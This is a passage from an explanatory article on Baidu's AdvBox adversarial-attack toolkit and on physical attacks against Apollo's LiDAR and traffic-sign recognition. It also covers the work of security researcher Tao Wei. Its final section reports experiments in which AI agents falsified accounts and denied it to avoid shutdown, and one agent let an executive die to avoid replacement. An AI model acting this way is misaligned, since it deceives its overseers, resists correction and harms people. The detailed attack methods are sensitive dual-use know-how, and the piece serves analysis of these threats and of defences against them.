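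For changes that depend on a single number, such as brightness, Perceptron can also compute a verified bound, which is a range within which no setting changes the model's answer for a given picture. This is a stronger result than a failed attack, because an attack that tries only some brightness levels could miss one that changes the answer. The guarantee covers only that picture and that kind of change.

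The examples need careful reading. In one, changing two pixels switches VGG11, another image classifier, from one wrong answer to another. The example for Google's explicit-image filter is described as shifting pixels, but its code lowers the contrast. The Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's public ranking of models, the *Leaderboard*, has only two plots, for salt-and-pepper noise and rotation, above the words "Coming Soon".

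### Faces, T-shirts and deepfakes

Goodman and colleagues also describe three demonstrations, without giving success rates. The first is a white-box attack on FaceNet, a face-recognition model that converts each face into a list of numbers and compares faces by the distance between their lists. X-Lab included this distance in the loss function so that the attack could change whom the model recognised. The paper shows one altered photograph that FaceNet misidentified.

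For the second, which X-Lab presented at DEF CON China in 2019, the team designed a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from an open-source object detector. The published pictures show the pattern on a sheet of paper instead of a shirt. The detector draws a box around whichever of two men is not behind the sheet. Goodman and colleagues wrote that their pattern was smaller than those in earlier work and coped better with folds and turns, but they gave no numbers, so readers cannot check the comparison.

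The third demonstration is a defence against deepfakes, which are pictures or videos in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's. AdvBox includes a script that sends files to a Baidu cloud service for checking. Users could not inspect that detector as they could the open-source attacks. Without published error rates, they also could not tell how often it wrongly labels a genuine video as fake.

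### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

AdvBox's attacks can show that a model is vulnerable, but a model that withstands them all may still be vulnerable. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) demonstrated this for thermometer encoding in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, two years before the AdvBox paper listed the encoding as a defence. With ten levels, the encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. Its inventors wanted to disrupt the nearly linear behaviour that FGSM exploits. However, a tiny change in the pixel usually flips none of the digits, so an ordinary attack finds no useful gradient and fails, even if the model is as easy to fool as before.

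Athalye and colleagues got around the encoding by treating each sudden step from 0 to 1 as a gradual ramp when they calculated the gradient. They still passed each picture through the real encoding to get the model's answer. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and let each pixel value change by up to about 3% of the brightness range.

| Defence | Accuracy under the inventors' own attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
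|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding made the combined defence worse. Seven of nine defences from ICLR 2018 relied on hiding the gradient, and the new attacks broke six of them completely and one partly. Athalye and colleagues also bypassed a reduction in the number of brightness levels, the operation on which feature squeezing is based. They could not refute the results for adversarial training, which makes it the best-supported defence in AdvBox.

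None of the attacks that AdvBox lists makes this kind of substitution. A user who tests the toolkit's thermometer encoding with the toolkit's own attacks could therefore get a misleadingly good score. Athalye and colleagues recommend testing with an adaptive attack, one designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. A library can supply the parts for such an attack, but a person has to study the defence and put them together. The same objection applies to Goodman and Wei's filters, since they chose the filter sizes to suit the noise they then tested.

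Averaging scores across attacks can also mislead. In *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, Carlini (2019) criticised DEEPSEC, a toolkit that Goodman and colleagues compare with their own, because its developers tested defences with attacks computed on undefended models and then averaged the results. If nine attacks leave a model with 90% accuracy and a tenth leaves it with none, the average is 81%, but an attacker would use the tenth.

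### Is AdvBox still in use?

X-Lab's successors seem to have abandoned AdvBox. The code last changed on 15 February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, and Perceptron's last recorded change is from August 2022. Goodman and colleagues' installation files still specify TensorFlow 1.10.1 and Keras 2.2.2, both from 2018, so running those parts requires recreating an old software environment or updating the code. One contributor made 300 of the project's 351 changes, which may help explain why work stopped. In its security advice, PaddlePaddle now directs users to another set of tools, PaddleSleeve, for tests with adversarial examples.

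Work on at least one newer toolkit, the Python library *AdvSecureNet* (2024), continued through 2025. The library was submitted to the Journal of Open Source Software in November 2024. Rutkiewicz, Morgan and Rocki (2025) extended it to new domains in December 2025, in a University of Zurich master's project of the same name.

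## How did Tao Wei and Baidu describe the danger to Baidu's own products?

Baidu's researchers described adversarial examples as a danger to self-driving cars in general and avoided commenting on Apollo, while the company's president called Apollo very robust. Wei seems to have made very few public statements on the subject during his years at Baidu. His name is on the Black Hat slides and several papers, but no interview from that time has been found in which he discusses the risk to Baidu's products.

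### The message of the Black Hat talk

Zhong and colleagues opened their 2018 talk with failures in cars that nobody had attacked. The first was unintended acceleration in Toyota cars. One group of investigators could not find the reported fault but warned that this "does not mean it could not occur". Other experts found unprotected critical variables in the software and linked the defects to unintended acceleration in vehicle tests. The second was a car that ran into the back of a fire truck. These cases illustrate that safety-critical software can have a dangerous fault even if testing hasn't found it.

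The speakers then said in a disclaimer that their talk did not target commercial autonomous driving systems, that they would not comment on weaknesses in existing ones, and that all their results were proofs of concept. At the end, they said that defence was hard and called for a good metric of safety and security, and for models that resist adversarial examples in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars.

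The disclaimer was accurate, since the team had attacked a general-purpose detector outside any car. It also spared Baidu the awkward question of whether its own products were vulnerable. According to InfoconDB's *Yunhan Jia*, one of the speakers was working on the security of deep-learning models in an "autonomous vehicle platform". The biography doesn't name the platform, but it was probably Apollo.

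### What Baidu's president said

Ya-Qin Zhang, then Baidu's president, was more willing to talk about the company's products. He oversaw its 1,200-person security division, whose slogan for 2018 was "AI Security". In an interview at the DEF CON conference, which Synced published in September 2018 as *Baidu President Ya-Qin Zhang Talks AI Security*, he said that Baidu had devoted most of its security resources to AI security over the previous two years. He said this included protecting account data as well as AI systems, and named two of those systems, Apollo and the voice assistant DuerOS.

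Zhang said little about DuerOS, which was on hundreds of millions of devices. He said Baidu had not yet seen any security issues with it. X-Lab's published attacks were on vision models, so they neither support nor contradict that claim.

On adversarial examples he was more specific. He described the stop-sign stickers, said that image-recognition networks can be very sensitive to angle, position and size, and concluded that Baidu needed to make its algorithms more robust. He then made two claims that outsiders can check:

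- Adversarial examples "cannot be used for large-scale attacks".
- After Baidu published Apollo's code, outside experts attacked the model and shared code for defending it, which helped to make the system very robust. More than half of Apollo's code, he added, was related to security.

Zhang did not explain the first claim, at least in the edited interview. The claim is plausible for stickers on road signs, because someone has to put up each one and it only affects the cars that pass, but much less so for online services, where a program can alter any number of pictures. X-Lab's later work on cloud services needed only two queries per picture.

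### Baidu's case in the 2019 white paper

A year later Baidu itself described the threat in much stronger terms, in an appendix to the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from TC260, the committee that sets China's national standards for information security. Baidu is listed third among the 29 institutional authors, after a government standards institute and Tsinghua University. Wei is not listed as an individual author. A Liu Yan is, and the head of X-Lab's AI security team has that name, but it is a common one. The paper is dated October 2019, and TC260 officially released it on 27 December, according to SESEC (2020), a European project that follows Chinese standards.

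Baidu wrote that adversarial attacks had "truly migrated from the laboratory environment into actual cyber confrontations" and increased the threats to privacy, property, traffic safety and public safety. It gave no example of such an attack on a car. More concretely, it warned that it expected people in the black market to use adversarial examples to get past malware detectors and content filters. Software can repeat those attacks with little effort, so Zhang's first claim seems too sweeping.

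Baidu presented AdvBox as its answer. One of the methods it described is a detector for adversarial inputs, which works roughly like this:

1. The software alters the input in two different ways.
2. It runs the original and both altered versions through the model.
3. It measures how much each new answer differs from the first.
4. If the larger difference exceeds a threshold, it treats the input as an attack and blocks it.

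This defense relies on adversarial examples being fragile, so that a small further change restores the right answer. An attacker who knows which alterations the software uses can look for an example that survives them. X-Lab's printed patches already had to survive shifts and tilts. Baidu also promised a fallback for extreme cases, switching off the model and using an alternative, but it did not describe how this would work in a moving car.

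The case study reads partly like an advertisement. Baidu calls AdvBox an "overall solution" just after saying that the industry has no comprehensive one. It also says AdvBox offers formal verification, but in the lab's public code that is a feature of Perceptron. The case study includes no test results for Apollo or any other product.

### Fake obstacles for Apollo's laser sensor

The best-known outside test of Apollo from this period used lasers instead of printed patterns. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make Apollo detect an obstacle a few metres ahead where there was none. A LiDAR sensor fires laser pulses in all directions and times the echoes to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. An attacker can send false echoes using a light sensor that picks up the LiDAR's pulses, a circuit that waits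 for a set time, and a second laser that fires back. The length of the delay determines how far away the false point appears.

The researchers could use this equipment to produce about 100 false points, 60 of them reliably, within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. A real car nearby can return up to a thousand points. When they simply added false points to Apollo's input, at 100 different angles and then in 100 random patterns, Apollo never reported an obstacle. Yulong Cao told Communications of the ACM that the model had learned what a real vehicle or pedestrian looks like, and that their device could not imitate anything that dense.

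They therefore looked for arrangements of points that would exploit the model's mistakes. Apollo divides the area around the car into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, seen from above, and describes the points in each cell by eight numbers, such as their count and greatest height. A neural network then gives each cell two scores, objectness (the probability that it belongs to an obstacle) and positiveness (the confidence of the detection). The attack minimises

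sum over all cells of (1 − positiveness × objectness) × weight,

where the weight is highest at the spot where the attacker wants the obstacle. The program may rotate the false points around the sensor, move them nearer or farther, and stretch their height, all of which the laser can reproduce. Ordinary optimisation often got stuck on poor solutions, so the researchers started it from many positions and kept the best result.

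They tested this on 300 frames from a 30-second recording that Baidu's Apollo team had made in Sunnyvale, California. With 60 false points, about 75% of attempts produced an obstacle. Later papers usually repeat this figure, but the average success rate across the different numbers of points was 43.3%, up from 18.9% without the extra starting positions. An arrangement that worked in one frame also worked, on average, in more than 75% of the next 15 frames, or about a second and a half of driving.

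So few points were enough partly because the grid discards much of the information about height. Apollo can therefore mistake reflections from the road for part of the obstacle. In one case the attacker added 20 points and Apollo reported an object made of 283 points. Cao and colleagues suggested removing ground reflections before building the grid, or giving the model more information about height.

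They also fed the false obstacles to Apollo 3.0 in Baidu's own simulator. Apollo stopped a car travelling at 43 km/h within a second. Another car, waiting at a red light, stayed where it was after the light turned green. A real car in the first test would brake hard but take longer to stop. The simulator has no physics engine, so the car does exactly what the software plans, and stopping from 43 km/h in one second takes a deceleration of about 12 metres per second squared, or 1.2 times gravity, which is more than ordinary tyres usually manage.

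The researchers in this study measured their spoofing equipment indoors and later added the spoofed points to recorded data. They did not fire a laser at a moving car, and they acknowledged that aiming at its sensor would be difficult and that they had not shown it could be done. They also assumed white-box access, which Apollo's open code made easy, and attacked only the LiDAR software, although a car could compare its output with that of cameras and radar.

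Baidu does not seem to have published a reply or announced a fix, and the researchers' project page, *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based AV Perception*, mentions neither. In a workshop version of *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), later researchers pointed out that the attack had worked on one model, Apollo 2.5, and reported that it did not carry over directly to all three of the newer models they tried. They developed a black-box attack instead, and their targets in the full paper included Apollo 5.0, the latest version at the time.

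### Baidu's part in attacks on Apollo

Some of the evidence against Zhang's second claim comes from Baidu. In July 2019, its research division and two American universities published a method for designing objects that Apollo's LiDAR software misses or mislabels. According to Synced's *Researchers Fool LiDAR with 3D-Printed Adversarial Objects* (2019), the team tested the method on Apollo, then 3D-printed some of the objects, which also went undetected in the real world.

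Two years later, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, attacked both kinds of sensor at once. Co-author Jin Fang worked at Baidu Research. The researchers changed an object's shape, which alters both the laser echoes and the camera image. This challenged engineers' assumption that several sensors make a car safer because an attacker is unlikely to fool them all. In a simulator, a car running Apollo 5.0 hit the altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. A printed object escaped detection by the LiDAR on a real vehicle in 99.1% of frames. The researchers tested both sensors together on a scale model less than a sixth of full size, where the object escaped detection 85% to 90% of the time.

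These results again depended on white-box access. With a search that used only the model's outputs and ran for about the same four hours, the success rate was 9%. Objects designed for one system worked on another about 75% of the time, but all four systems came from two open-source projects, Apollo and Autoware. The team informed 31 companies developing or testing self-driving vehicles. By 18 May 2021, 19 had replied, and most of those were still investigating whether the attack affected them. The public summary does not indicate whether Baidu was among them.

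Zhang's description of Apollo as "very robust" was too strong, though he may well have been right that outsiders improved it. Apollo 2.5 and 3.0, both released in 2018, the year of his interview, treated a few dozen false points as an obstacle. The share of code devoted to security reflects effort and is a poor guide to how hard the perception models are to fool. Open code lets friendly experts find mistakes, but it also gives attackers the gradients they need.

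### Patch attacks on cars that people can buy

Most of these experiments used open-source systems, and attacks on commercial cars have been less reliable. But in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), researchers reported that printed signs consistently deceived a production car's built-in sign reader under real driving conditions. They called this the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

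Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four vehicle models, all from best-selling brands in the United States. They computed the patches on public models and used them against the cars' private ones. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for such transfers. Poor reproduction of the attacks probably does not explain the gap, because the team's versions matched or exceeded the published success rates, at least approximately, on the original models.

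The other two combinations worked every time, so a low average offers little reassurance to the owner of an affected car, especially as the researchers did not reveal which brands they tested.

Wang and colleagues found a likely reason for most of the failures. Once a commercial system has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign and its position until the car has passed. To hide a sign, a patch must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise it. If there are ten such moments and the patch has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign for the whole approach only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results with this effect included, the success rates of some attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

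The same memory makes false signs more dangerous, because the car keeps a false sign in memory after detecting it once. If a pattern has a 10% chance of producing a false sign at each of ten moments, it succeeds at least once in 65% of approaches. The road tests covered only hiding, so the 6.67% figure does not measure how often a false sign would fool these cars. X-Lab had made a similar point about hiding objects from a detector in its tracking paper.

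Laboratory scores can also overstate how well patches work in practice. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Yuxin Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that this often happens with the usual measure, a detector's mean average precision. They also found that patches trained on low-resolution pictures often stop working on the high-resolution images common in driving data. They proposed a stricter measure of success and a stronger attack to go with it, so better measurement can also help attackers.

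An ordinary patch affects every vulnerable car that passes, so someone is likely to notice. In *L-HAWK*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch that stays harmless until the attacker points a laser at a particular car's camera. The laser adds coloured stripes to the image, and the detector fails only when the patch and the stripes appear together. The attack succeeded 92.8% of the time on average against four stationary cameras and 56% of the time at 50 km/h. The average was just above 44% against models that the researchers had not used to design the patch. The laser worked from more than 50 metres away, but keeping it aimed at a moving camera takes much more work than putting up a sticker.

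Limited transfer is still the main obstacle for an attacker. Printed patterns, injected signals and specially shaped objects tend to lose much of their effect on an unfamiliar model, and more so on a different kind of sensor. This supports a narrower version of Zhang's first claim: a single printed pattern is unlikely to fool most cars on the road. It could still fool many cars of the same model if they all run the same software.

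### Wei's views at Ant Group

Wei has spoken much more freely since leaving Baidu, though mostly about other risks. In 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 数据猿, in *专访蚂蚁集团韦韬*, asked him about AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. He described three ways of losing control: people lose control of the AI, the AI loses track of its own work and piles one faulty correction on another, and the use of AI leads to data leaks. To illustrate the first, he retold two experiments without saying who had run them. In one, researchers told agents that their company might fail and that they would then be switched off. According to Wei, every leading model falsified the accounts and denied it. In the other, an agent took two seconds to decide to let a technology chief die because he planned to replace the system. Without the original studies, readers cannot tell how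 the researchers set up these tests or whether "every" is accurate.

Wei's remedy is to surround the model with ordinary software. Experts write down the permitted steps using only sequences, loops and branches, so that an agent cannot skip a checkpoint, and fixed code handles any step that must always happen the same way. This guarantees that a check takes place, but not that the model answers correctly. Wei accepts that some errors will remain. He said that the cost of absolute security is unbearable and that contracts and insurance should cover the rest. His company sells such a system, so he has a commercial interest in this view. In 2018 he and his colleagues called for models that resist attack, but he now expects models to fail and plans for it. This is closer to his older work on memory safety, which didn't rely on programmers to avoid mistakes.
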